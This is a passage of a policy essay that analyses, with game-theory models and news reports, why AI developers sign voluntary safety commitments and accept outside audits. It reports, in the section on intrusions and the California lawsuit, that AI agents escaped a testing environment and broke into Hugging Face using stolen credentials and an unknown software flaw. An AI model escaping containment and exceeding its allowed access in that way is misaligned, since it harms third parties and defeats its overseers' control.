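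Regulation by Congress was a more distant threat. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *AI Leaders Commit to White House Supported Guidelines* described American legislators as still gathering information and not close to passing a national law. The administration had chosen voluntary commitments partly because it worried that regulation would be too slow, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Firms Plan New Privacy Commitments Soon, White House Says* (2023). The linguist Emily Bender suggested to Tech Brew that a split Congress had left the White House unable to do much directly. The companies therefore had good reason to expect an executive order, but much less to expect a statute.

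Developers could hardly have signed to stop the order, since the White House announced it on the same day as the commitments. Signing might have reduced the pressure on Congress, though. Morrison Foerster thought the commitments could "perhaps forestall regulation" if legislators saw companies complying on their own. Ee and O’Brien, writing for the research organisation GovAI in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, considered it unclear whether the commitments would become "a building block for or a blocker to regulation".

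The companies explained the commitments as a way to influence future rules. The text they adopted describes the commitments as "designed to advance a generative AI legal and policy regime". Anna Makanju, then OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, said that policymakers around the world were considering new laws and that the commitments contributed concrete practices to the discussion. Nick Clegg of Meta told FedScoop that they created "a model for other governments to follow". These statements don't rule out that the companies signed to avoid a law, since a company with that motive would be unlikely to say so. But a company can also want a law if it resembles what the company already does.

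Microsoft went further and supported a licensing regime for highly capable models, according to *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (O'Brien and Miller, 2023). O'Brien and Miller also reported that some experts and smaller competitors worried that regulation would help OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, because newcomers could not afford to comply. If that worry was justified, the large developers had less to fear from a law than the threat explanation assumes.

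The commitments were also easy to meet. Bloomberg Government's *Biden Vows to Stay ‘Vigilant’ on AI as Firms Unveil Safeguards* noted that they formalised and expanded some measures major developers were already taking. Companies had to report risks such as bias but did not have to eliminate them, and they needed no outside group's approval to release a model. A White House official told FedScoop that some of the promises would change what companies were doing. Even so, a small chance of regulation or a modest gain in reputation would have justified signing.

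A White House release from September 2023, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, called the second round of commitments "an important bridge to government action". The 2023 record thus supports the view that developers signed expecting regulation, but it gives much weaker support to the view that they signed to prevent it.

### The European code: a law already passed

In the European Union, the law had already passed when companies decided whether to sign. The AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. Three weeks earlier, the European Commission had published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, written by independent experts, which sets out how providers could meet those duties. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing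 systemic risk.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Act binds developers whether or not they sign. Signing makes it simpler to show compliance. A signatory can point to the measures in the Code, and the Commission can focus on whether the company follows them. A company that does not sign must show in some other way that it meets the same legal duties, and it can expect more questions. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon all signed.

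Meta refused to sign. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond what the Act required. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, objecting that other parts would harm innovation and that the copyright provisions overreached. It must therefore show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright.

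Fear of the AI Act cannot explain why Google signed and Meta did not, because both faced the same Act. Each was choosing whether to comply by signing the Code or in some other way. In the bargaining model, the disagreement point had changed from a possible law to a certain one, which a developer would have to obey without the convenience of the Code. Meta evidently thought the convenience was not worth the extra obligations.

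Meta did sign the 2023 commitments and the Accord, neither of which has a stated penalty. This could mean that Meta makes promises freely when breaking them has few consequences, but it is equally consistent with Kaplan's explanation that the Code demanded too much. xAI's decision is easier to interpret. The company accepted the Code's safety chapter and rejected the others, so it apparently did not find the safety commitments the most burdensome part.

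The companies made these choices a year before the Commission could punish anyone. Since 2 August 2026, it has had the power to demand documents from providers, evaluate their models, and order them to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Meta's refusal to sign the Code now carries a more definite risk than it did in 2025, because Meta has to persuade officials with these powers that its own method of compliance is good enough.

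### 2026: a president who wanted no law

The Accord is the hardest case for the view that developers sign because they fear regulation, because the president who signed it had already rejected new rules. On 14 September 2026, two weeks before the signing, Trump mocked industry leaders who were asking for regulation and called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The same day he said that existing powers were adequate, which suggested, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), that he would not sign a bill setting new rules for AI. Schelling's point about commitment applies in reverse, since a president who has publicly ruled out a law cannot easily threaten companies with one.

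Congress was considering much stricter measures than the Accord. In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the Frontier Act with four co-sponsors. The bill would require audits of developers and let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development in the face of "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN. In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would require developers to show that they were taking reasonable precautions. Reuters reported that, under the bill, the commerce secretary could send government auditors to test developers' products, and the government might be able to block the release of an unsafe model, subject to challenge in a federal court.

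That draft would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), and developers might welcome this. Reuters described the provision more narrowly, as a bar on states enforcing their own laws on certain risks from AI models. Such a bill could be partly a threat and partly an improvement for a company facing different rules in many states.

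None of these bills was close to passing. The House had only one week of business left before a break that would last until after the November elections. On 16 September, Senator John Kennedy asked the Senate to fast-track his bill requiring an emergency "kill switch" in advanced AI systems. Rand Paul, a fellow Republican, objected, and that was enough to stop it (Anews, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). By 1 October, another Republican objection had stopped an AI safety bill from Democratic senator Mark Warner (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*, 2026).

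Kennedy had asked for unanimous consent, which lets the Senate skip its usual steps if nobody objects, so a single objection is weak evidence of how many senators supported the bill. The state of the negotiations is better evidence. On the morning of the Accord, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the election. So the six companies signed when a federal law was unlikely to pass soon, though a company could still have worried about what the next Congress would do.

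### The intrusions, the states and the voters

The pressure that did exist came largely from intrusions by AI agents that summer. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its AI agents had escaped an isolated testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). In September a researcher resigned from Anthropic, warning publicly that AI could kill everyone within a decade, and the heads of several developers called for a slower pace. AI-related shares fell around the world on 14 September. Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had reason to reassure investors as well as legislators.

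State governments can act without the president's agreement. On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its testing practices. The state claims that OpenAI misled the public about safety and that its conduct was a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a community or a considerable number of people. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports the state's claim that about 700 agents took part in the attack over roughly two and a half days. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on the claims.

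California is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, each defendant would owe only $200,000. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and it is asking for a court order forcing the company to change its practices. Either could cost OpenAI much more than the penalties. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out his company over a problem that every major laboratory had identified. He said OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports on the incident.

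The suit is a credible sign that states will act, because California had a lot to lose by antagonising the industry. AI companies in the state attracted $366 billion of venture capital in 2026, about 90% of the national total, according to an August report cited in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Half of that money was linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and it helped turn a state budget deficit into a surplus.

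A few days before California sued OpenAI, the consumer group Public Citizen and other non-profit organisations sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX, seeking a halt to further AI development, according to the Russian trade publication Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности* (2026). An FTC official confirmed on 30 September that the agency was also investigating AI developers. That inquiry had reportedly begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, so the disclosure cannot have prompted it.

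A developer that signs an agreement can hope that legislators will lose interest in a bill, but the Accord gives it no protection against a lawsuit. Signing may even increase the risk of a suit, since California's case rests partly on the claim that OpenAI's promises about safety were deceptive. Tech Policy Press had expected the 2023 commitments to help the FTC in the same way. A developer worried mainly about litigation might therefore sign to show that it takes care, but insist on vague language. The Accord's use of "believe" and "should" would fit this explanation, though six companies that could not agree on firmer terms might have produced the same wording.

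Voters may have put more pressure on the White House than on the companies. Sanger describes data centres as one of the most contentious issues of the midterm elections, and a signing ceremony let Trump show concern about AI without supporting a law. Bender suspected a similar motive in 2023, telling Tech Brew that officials "want to look like they're doing something".

A government also has power over developers because it buys their products and issues permits they need. The 2023 fact sheet mentioned forthcoming guidance on how federal agencies should buy and use AI, and Sanger notes that OpenAI and Anthropic need more government approvals for a new data centre than for a new model. Neither the 2023 commitments nor the Accord makes contracts or permits conditional on signing. A company that depends on federal goodwill might still hesitate to refuse a president's invitation, but Microsoft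 and Amazon did not sign the Accord, even though both have large cloud computing businesses with the government.

### What the dates can show

| Date in 2026 | Event | Possible effect on the Accord |
|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI discloses the intrusion; members of the House introduce the Frontier Act | Raised the threat before the signing |
| 14 September | Trump rejects new rules | Lowered the threat before the signing |
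| 16 September | Paul stops the kill switch bill | Lowered the threat before the signing |
| 29 September | Press reports that Senate talks have stalled; six companies sign | |
| October | California serves OpenAI with an investigative subpoena | None on the signing, unless OpenAI expected it |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | None on the signing, unless OpenAI expected it; could have affected the December deadlines |
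| 3 December | The companies agree to deadlines | |

California's lawsuit came seven weeks after the signing, so it cannot have caused the companies to sign, although OpenAI's lawyers may well have expected legal trouble from July onwards. The suit could have influenced the deadlines, which the companies accepted 17 days later. But the administration's task force had its own reasons to add detail to a document that critics had called empty, and the dates fit either explanation.

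Events before the signing are also hard to interpret, because one event can produce several motives. The Hugging Face intrusion alarmed legislators and showed developers that their own controls had failed. A company that hired an auditor afterwards might have been worried about Congress, its customers or its next model. Sanger adds that many of the executives at the signing were already taking the steps in the Accord. If so, the agreement required little change from them, and their signatures are weak evidence of how much they feared regulation.

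Differences between companies are more informative than dates. Microsoft and Amazon faced the same Congress as the six signatories and stayed out, so the federal threat alone was not enough to bring in every large developer. Another test is whether companies kept their expensive promises after Trump overrode Biden's executive order, since a company that had made promises only to influence regulation then lost much of its reason to keep them. Internal documents, which lawsuits sometimes make public, could settle the question more directly.

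### Agreements as an escape from over-regulation

A developer can also have a reason to sign other than fear of a law. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race between two teams for a large prize. A team that follows safety precautions gives up a small amount of payoff at every step and moves at speed 1. A team that ignores them moves at a faster speed, s, but risks a disaster that would wipe out its winnings.

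In the main simulations, the prize is 10,000 and s is 1.5. The table shows roughly what each team can expect if the risk of disaster is 50%. It leaves out the small costs and earnings along the way and counts winnings in proportion to speed, because a faster team finishes sooner.

| | Other team safe | Other team unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe team receives** | 5,000 | 0 |
| **Unsafe team receives** | 7,500 | 3,750 |

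Each team does better by ignoring safety, whatever the other does, yet both would do better if both acted safely (5,000 each) than if both ignored safety (3,750 each). This conflict arises when the risk of disaster is between 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s), or about 33% to 78% here. Above that range, teams learn to act safely without any rule. Below it, speed is worth the risk to both teams, and punishing them for it would leave them worse off. Han and his co-authors call this over-regulation, and it is hard to avoid because nobody knows the risk of a new technology early on.

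The proposed solution is to let the teams decide whether to make a binding agreement, which takes effect only if both accept it. If a team then breaks the agreement, the other team or an outside institution slows it down. A team that refuses to sign is not punished. The simulations follow a population of 100 players who tend to copy whoever is doing well. When the risk is low, most refuse to sign and race ahead. At moderate risk, the most common strategy is to sign, act safely with others who sign, and punish those who cheat.

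Players in this model sign because their partners will act safely only towards those who have also signed. The threat is that rivals will otherwise race, so an agreement could attract developers even under a president who opposes regulation. This motive would also fit the calls for a slower pace that several developers made in September 2026.

The result depends on penalties that the American agreements lack. When punishing a cheater slows the punisher just as much, players in the simulations may sign and then ignore safety. The EU's arrangement differs from the model in another way, because a company that refuses to sign the Code is still subject to the AI Act.

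Like Segerson's condition, the model leaves out harm to outsiders such as Hugging Face. The public may therefore want to forbid a risk that both developers would willingly take, and a developer that honestly declined to sign would still be dangerous.

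## What does a developer gain when outsiders can check its claims?

A developer may also accept verification because it wants people to believe its safety claims. Any company can announce that its model is safe, and a careless company has as much reason to do so as a careful one, so the announcement alone doesn't help buyers tell them apart.

Careful developers struggle to earn back what they spend on safety when buyers cannot check it. Suppose five developers sell models whose safety is worth 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 to buyers. Buyers know the five values but not which developer each belongs to. All five developers claim to be the safest, and buyers, unable to tell them apart, pay each the average, 50. A developer that spent 60 to raise its safety from 0 to 100 would still receive 50, because buyers could not see the improvement.

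### How silence becomes bad news

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) uses the example of a monopolist selling boxes of apples to show how proof can solve this problem. Buyers can see that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples, and know that the seller knows the number. The seller may keep quiet but cannot lie, since anyone can count the apples after the sale. A seller with three apples could have said "at least three", so buyers conclude that a seller who says nothing has none. They also take "at least six" to mean exactly six. Because buyers assume the worst that the seller's words allow, the seller earns most by stating the true number. Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) makes a similar argument.

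The same reasoning applies to the five developers if verification is free. The safest will not accept the average of 50 when it can prove that it is worth 100. Once it has done so, the other four are worth 37.5 on average, so the developer worth 75 proves its value too. The remaining three average 25, so the developer worth 50 does the same. The last two average 12.5, so the developer worth 25 also proves its value. The worst developer has nothing to gain from proof and stays silent, and buyers can infer from this that it is worth 0.

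If verification costs 20, the two worst developers stay silent. The table shows what each developer keeps after paying for any verification.

| Value of the developer's safety | No verification possible | Free verification | Verification costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 100 | 80 |
| 75 | 50 | 75 | 55 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 30 |
| 25 | 50 | 25 | 12.5 (silent) |
| 0 | 50 | 0 | 12.5 (silent) |

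The developer worth 25 would keep only 5 after paying for verification, but it gets 12.5 by staying silent. If buyers assumed that any silent developer was worth 0, the developer worth 25 would pay for verification to earn its 5, and the buyers' assumption would be correct. Either outcome could last, depending on what buyers believe.

A developer can volunteer for outside checks and still be worse off than if such checks were impossible. The developer worth 50 keeps only 30 after verification, but would have kept 50 if nobody could verify anything. It still chooses verification because it would now keep even less by staying silent. The three verifications cost 60 in total, so the five developers together keep 190 instead of 250.

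The public gains because verification lets developers benefit from being safer. A developer that raises its value from 25 to 75 keeps 55 instead of 12.5, but would have gained nothing from the same improvement without verification.

Grossman's argument assumes that buyers can easily check a claim, which requires the claim to be precise. He gives the example of a doctor who says "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world". Nobody can verify this, because "best" has no definite meaning. A developer's promise of "robust" testing is unverifiable for the same reason. Grossman also assumes that the seller knows the product's quality. AI developers often do not know everything their models can do, so a developer might say nothing about a dangerous ability because it has not found one or has not looked.

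### Why silence often works anyway

Real people are less suspicious than Grossman's buyers. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the theory in a two-player laboratory game. The sender privately learned a whole number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it truthfully or stay silent. The receiver then guessed the number and earned more for an accurate guess, while the sender earned more for a high one. In theory, a sender should reveal every number above 1.

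Senders revealed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones because they expected receivers to guess too high when they saw no number. On average, these expectations were accurate. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. A VoxEU column on the research concluded that policymakers should help customers understand what silence means.

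If trusting buyers in the earlier example treated every silent developer as average and paid it 50, only the developers with models worth 75 and 100 would pay 20 for verification. The other three would collect 50 each for models worth 25 on average. A developer that improved its model from 0 to 50 would earn nothing extra.

The finding about feedback matters for AI because buyers may not see a model's flaws in ordinary use. Someone who buys a faulty laptop usually discovers the fault within weeks, but a model with weak protection against a rare and severe kind of misuse may work well for years. Its buyers would get little of the feedback that might teach them to distrust developers that don't disclose safety information.

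### Checks that cost a careless developer more

Some kinds of safety are too hard to verify directly, and Grossman considers warranties as a substitute. A buyer may be unable to judge how well a factory built a car, but can easily tell whether the car breaks down. A warranty against breakdowns is then a costly signal, which people believe because a seller with a worse product would not find it worth the cost.

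Suppose a developer promises to pay customers 100 after a serious security failure. A careful developer has a 2% chance of such a failure, so the promise costs it 2 on average. For a careless developer with a 30% chance, it costs 30. If the promise brings in 10 of extra income, the careful developer gains 8 and the careless one loses 20. Customers can therefore believe that a developer making the promise is careful, provided it has the money to pay. A company that would go bankrupt after a large accident can offer a generous warranty at little cost.

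Admitting an evaluator who may publish criticism can work in the same way, because a careless developer has more problems for the evaluator to find. Even a developer with a good reputation risks public criticism. In May 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of a risk report that Anthropic had issued in February. METR said publicly that it did not think the report's conclusion was adequately supported. Anthropic had cited a survey about the use of its models. METR considered the survey weak evidence about the overall level of risk because of its sample size and the framing of its questions. METR also thought the argument overlooked a possible large acceleration of AI research.

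Anthropic widened METR's access in October, even though METR had just criticised it in public. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal tools similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Choosing a recent critic suggests that Anthropic wanted more than praise. But its chief executive had promised embedded evaluators in September, so going back on the plan would also have been embarrassing.

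### What developers say about their reasons

Anthropic says it cannot publish everything about its safety work, Infobae reports, because some of the information could help malicious people and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. The company therefore gives evaluators deep access to its work, and they share evidence and reasoned conclusions about the risks. It says a suitable evaluator needs expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish.

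An outside evaluator can confirm a developer's claim without publishing all the facts that support it. This makes proving the claim much less risky for the developer, a benefit that Grossman's model leaves out. The model assumes that a seller can disclose a fact to buyers at no cost, but an AI developer that publishes a fact also discloses it to rivals and attackers.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks because a bank knows its own risks better than any outsider. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* says Anthropic admits the comparison is imperfect. The law requires a bank to accept examiners it cannot choose, while Anthropic invited METR.

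When Anthropic offered to pay outsiders to develop safety tests in 2024, it said the funding was "intended to elevate the entire field of AI safety", according to Digital Trends' *Anthropic aims to fix one of the biggest problems in AI*. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports a more commercial reason, which is that AI companies present outside evaluators as a way to develop the technology safely without slowing down. If governments and the public accept that argument, the developer gains the freedom to keep building, which could be worth far more than a higher price for its product.

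All of these are the companies' own descriptions of their motives. A developer that cared only about its reputation would probably give the same reasons, so what a developer says is weaker evidence of its motives than the burdens it accepts.

### Would customers pay for a safer model?

Car safety ratings give some reason to hope that AI developers will accept outside checks voluntarily. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* cites Euro NCAP, which has published independent crash test ratings since 1997. Carmakers take part voluntarily and actively because they value strong ratings. The ratings put all cars on one scale, so buyers can compare them without understanding crash engineering. Frontier AI models have no equivalent. The article proposes that, as a first step, developers agree on how to run the same public tests and sign a joint report of the results.

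Business customers have more reason than private users to care about safety, because they may have to pay for a model's mistakes. Tsoy's *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) gives the example of a travel agency whose chatbot offers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Tsoy analyzes a market with one AI provider and at least two competing firms that use its technology. The provider decides how much to spend on safety training and then negotiates a fee with each firm. The firms can add their own safety training before they compete for customers. Accidents cost the firms money but do not directly harm the provider, which benefits from safety only because firms will pay more for a safer model.

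Competition generally leads the firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The provider may invest too little, because its work benefits every firm and bargaining gives it only part of the gain. Let φ be the provider's bargaining power, from 0 to 1, and let ρ measure how useful the provider's training data is for the firms' own tasks. Where the firms also do some safety training themselves and pay a fixed subscription, the provider's safety data as a share of the best amount for the industry is:

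φ^(1/(1 − ρ))

If φ and ρ are both 0.5, the share is a quarter. Safety rules can raise investment, but Tsoy finds that strict rules cut profits and might drive the provider out of the market.

Firms in this model already know how safe the AI is, so the model cannot show the value of verification. If firms could not observe safety, they would have no reason to pay more for a safer AI, and the provider would lose its motive to invest in safety. Verification could restore that motive, but the model suggests that the provider would still invest too little even if the checks were perfect. Tsoy also limits the analysis to relatively minor errors and excludes catastrophic risks, which are the main subject of the agreements with governments.

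*The Two Genie Game* (Lewis-Sandy, 2026) asks whether users would switch to an AI agent that pleases them less but does less harm. It imagines a village with two genies. One does whatever makes a villager feel that a wish has come true, while the other considers the harm to everybody and sometimes refuses. Villagers can recognise afterwards that a wish was not really fulfilled, and they tell each other. The village never forgets a harm, and its resources gradually run out.

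The harm-reducing genie can win even if it is somewhat less useful to each villager, but only if gossip corrects the first genie's exaggerations by a wide margin and enough villagers have already switched. If the tipping point is 40% of the village, the model requires more than 1/(0.5 − 0.4) = 10 villagers who judge independently. The village must also be small enough to finish switching before its resources run out.

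A genie can win the market without benefiting the village. Suppose a wish reduces harm from deceit by 3 but increases harm from greed by 4. If the genie's audit counts only deceit, it records an improvement of 3, but villagers who care equally about both are worse off by 1. They may still choose this genie if it is much more useful to them personally. Once everyone uses it, villagers have no rival to compare it with, and nothing in the model corrects the mistake.

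The audit in Lewis-Sandy's model is the AI agent's own assessment of its actions, so the paper does not test outside verification. Its warning also applies to outside audits, though. If customers reward whatever an auditor measures, developers have little reason to improve anything else.

### Investors, insurers and courts

Investors who buy shares in a developer take on its risk of accidents and lawsuits. They may value outside checks especially before a first public share sale, when the company has little stock market record. John Strand, who owns the security company Black Hills Information Security, told Global Security Mag that models "going rogue is an actual business risk" (*Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2024) describes model evaluations as critical to investment decisions, though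 it discusses evaluations of models' general capabilities.

The evidence that investors reward verified safety is circumstantial. Anthropic was preparing a share sale when it promised to admit evaluators, but it was also facing intense public alarm, which may also explain the promise. AI shares fell on 14 September, which shows that investors react to news about safety, but the fall was industry-wide and does not show that they distinguish careful developers from careless ones. Voluntary checks may also add less in a share sale than elsewhere because, as Grossman notes, securities law already contains the best examples of compulsory disclosure.

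An insurer faces the same problem as the buyers in the earlier example. One developer has a 2% chance of a failure that costs 100, and the other has a 30% chance. An insurer that cannot tell them apart would have to charge each about 16 to cover its expected losses. The careful developer could pay as little as 2 if it proved that it was the careful one. This saving is so far a prediction from theory. To offer it, an insurer would have to know how much a good evaluation lowers the chance of an accident, and there have been few comparable accidents to calculate that from.

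Courts provide a more definite incentive. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* (February 2025), Wildeford explains that a court deciding whether a company was negligent often looks at what similar companies do. A safety practice that experts support and many developers follow can become the standard of reasonable care even if some do not. Wildeford draws on *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, by van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, who argue that existing law could make a developer liable for careless development, such as releasing a model that creates a destructive computer worm.

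A developer that lets outside evaluators check its claims can offer a court some evidence that it took care. It also raises the standard for its rivals, since a company without outside checks becomes harder to defend once most of the industry has them. Verification helps in court only if the developer acts on the results, because an evaluator's written warning could be damaging evidence against one that ignored it.

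### Staff and the public

Employees understand a developer's models better than customers do, and the most skilled can easily find other jobs. Their influence has varied. After employees protested in 2018 against Project Maven, a US military AI project, Google announced that it would no longer develop AI for weapons or surveillance. Wildeford recounts that Google later took part in Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract with Israel, and dismissed employees who protested against it, and that in 2025 it formally dropped the 2018 pledge, citing competition and a complex geopolitical situation.

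Pressure from staff can lead a developer to make a promise that does not last. Outside evaluators might help by giving worried employees someone to talk to who does not report to their managers. In October 2026, METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, according to Reuters. It is harder to establish whether such access helps a company recruit or keep researchers, since people also choose employers for pay, colleagues and computing power.

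The public can reward a developer with trust or punish it by demanding regulation. Wildeford thinks this pressure is real but works only while people and governments keep paying attention. A developer can get credit for a promise while the subject is in the news and quietly abandon it later. Verification makes this harder only if the evaluator keeps checking after public interest fades.

### What government testers know

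A developer can benefit from government testing even if the results stay private. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that work with CAISI and UK AISI had helped them find and fix weaknesses in their systems. Both companies wanted to continue this work, so their accounts may be generous, but the benefit is plausible.

Governments employ specialists in weapons, espionage and cyberattacks, some of whose knowledge is classified. A company cannot write a good test for knowledge that its staff are not allowed to have. A government tester can ask a model questions about a weapon and tell the developer that an answer is dangerous without explaining why. The developer can then strengthen its safeguards before an attacker finds the same weakness. Stronger safeguards lower h₁, the chance of an accident in Segerson's condition from the earlier section on bargaining, and so reduce the developer's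 expected losses.

The desire for technical help explains the testing agreements with CAISI better than it explains the Accord. A private auditor hired under the Accord may have excellent engineers but will usually lack access to classified intelligence. A developer that wanted only technical help would also prefer to keep the results private, because the benefit does not depend on publicity.

### Credit that an audit has not earned

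A developer can gain just as much from a weak audit as from a strict one if people mistake the weak audit for a strict one. Suppose the five developers can each buy a weak audit for 5, and all of them pass. If buyers think only developers with models worth 75 or 100 could pass, they will pay 87.5 for each model. Even the worst developer keeps 82.5 after paying for the audit, while buyers receive models worth 50 on average. Once buyers discover this, they learn nothing from a pass, and the careful developers must pay for a stricter audit to be believed.

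A reader who knew only that outsiders had tested GPT-4 before release could easily have given OpenAI too much credit. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR's early work with Anthropic, OpenAI and others consisted of informal pilot tests without guaranteed access. The post also quotes OpenAI's report on GPT-4, which discusses tests by the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. OpenAI wrote that the centre would still need to test the final version and do its own further training of the model before anyone could reliably judge the model's risky abilities.

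The size of the audit team also limits what an audit can cover. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory because they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. In security audits of large systems, he had seen two auditors find real problems in the areas they had time to reach, but he called the rest "sampling error dressed up as assurance". Krell's industry sells security assessments, so it has an interest in larger audits. Still, his objection is sound if readers take a clean report on part of a company's work as approval of the whole.

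An evaluator may also depend on the companies it judges. Bansal and Maini warn that private evaluators can have financial conflicts of interest and that their results can be biased even when they act in good faith. Anthropic says its evaluators must not depend on it financially. But Reuters reports that experts still worry about independence because Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. An evaluator that wants to be chosen again has a reason to be lenient, and customers cannot easily tell from its report whether it was.

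## Can one company concede first and bring its rivals along?

If one developer accepts outside checks first, whether its rivals follow depends largely on how much time and how many customers they could gain by refusing.

In this invented game, two developers each decide whether to accept verification. Each earns 8 if both accept and 5 if both refuse. A developer that accepts alone earns 3. The table shows one developer's earnings in two versions of the game, which differ only in what a developer earns by refusing while its rival accepts.

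| | Rival accepts | Rival refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Accept (both versions)** | 8 | 3 |
| **Refuse, in the Prisoner's Dilemma** | 9 | 5 |
| **Refuse, in the Stag Hunt** | 6 | 5 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each developer does better by refusing, whatever its rival does, so both get 5 when they could have had 8 if both accepted. In the Stag Hunt, a developer does best by copying its rival. If p is the chance that the rival accepts, accepting is worth 8p + 3(1 − p) and refusing is worth 6p + 5(1 − p), so the developer should accept when p is at least a half.

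A developer that accepts first can bring its rival along only in the Stag Hunt. Suppose it accepts in public and cannot withdraw. In the Stag Hunt, the rival earns 8 by following and 6 by refusing, so it follows, and both developers are better off. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the rival refuses and earns 9, which leaves the first developer with 3. A developer may not know which game its rival is playing. If both would otherwise refuse, conceding first is the better choice when there is more than a 40% chance that the rival will follow.

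### Turning one game into the other

Anything that cuts the reward for exploiting a careful rival from 9 to below 8 turns the dilemma into a Stag Hunt. Customers might do this by insisting on verified models, or a court might do it by treating a developer without outside checks as negligent. A developer's fear of a disaster can have the same effect.

Suppose each unverified developer adds five percentage points to the chance of a disaster that would cost both developers 30. Refusing alone is now worth 9 − 1.5 = 7.5, which is less than the 8 from accepting together. Accepting alone is worth 1.5 and joint refusal is worth 2, so neither developer wants to be the only one to accept. The best choice changes with the cost of the disaster:

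| Cost of the disaster to each developer | If the rival accepts | If the rival refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Below 20 | Refuse | Refuse |
| 20 to 40 | Accept | Refuse |
| Above 40 | Accept | Accept |

A developer's decision depends on the loss it expects to bear itself. A developer that thinks its own model adds two percentage points of risk instead of five will still refuse if it would lose 30 in the disaster. Evidence about the danger can therefore change developers' incentives without any new law, and the Hugging Face intrusion may have done so for some of them. A company also cannot lose more than it owns, so it may give too little weight to the largest disasters.

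Faster progress can instead make developers less willing to accept verification. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and Claude, the company's AI model, wrote much of it. Code volume is a crude measure of progress, but if AI helps developers build better AI faster, a few weeks' delay sets a developer further back, and refusing while a rival waits becomes more tempting.

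*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) identifies five conditions under which developers are more likely to cooperate on safety, each corresponding to a number in the game: they trust each other more (a higher p), gain more from joint care (the 8), lose less by being careful alone (the 3), gain less by exploiting a careful rival (the 9), and expect worse results if nobody is careful (the 5). The paper similarly explains that drug companies do not usually compete by cutting safety because regulation, lawsuits and customers already make unsafe products expensive for the firms that sell them.

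Their analysis assumes that arriving first brings at least a moderate advantage. They admit this may not hold, since later entrants can learn from the leader's mistakes. They also acknowledge that developers may be unable to tell whether a rival is keeping its word. Verification helps with this, because a developer in the Stag Hunt needs good reason to believe that its rival has accepted too.

### Safety in a close race

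Developers can also choose how much care to take, rather than only whether to accept or refuse. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

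Suppose no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. But the team also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when:

s = μ / (e × n)

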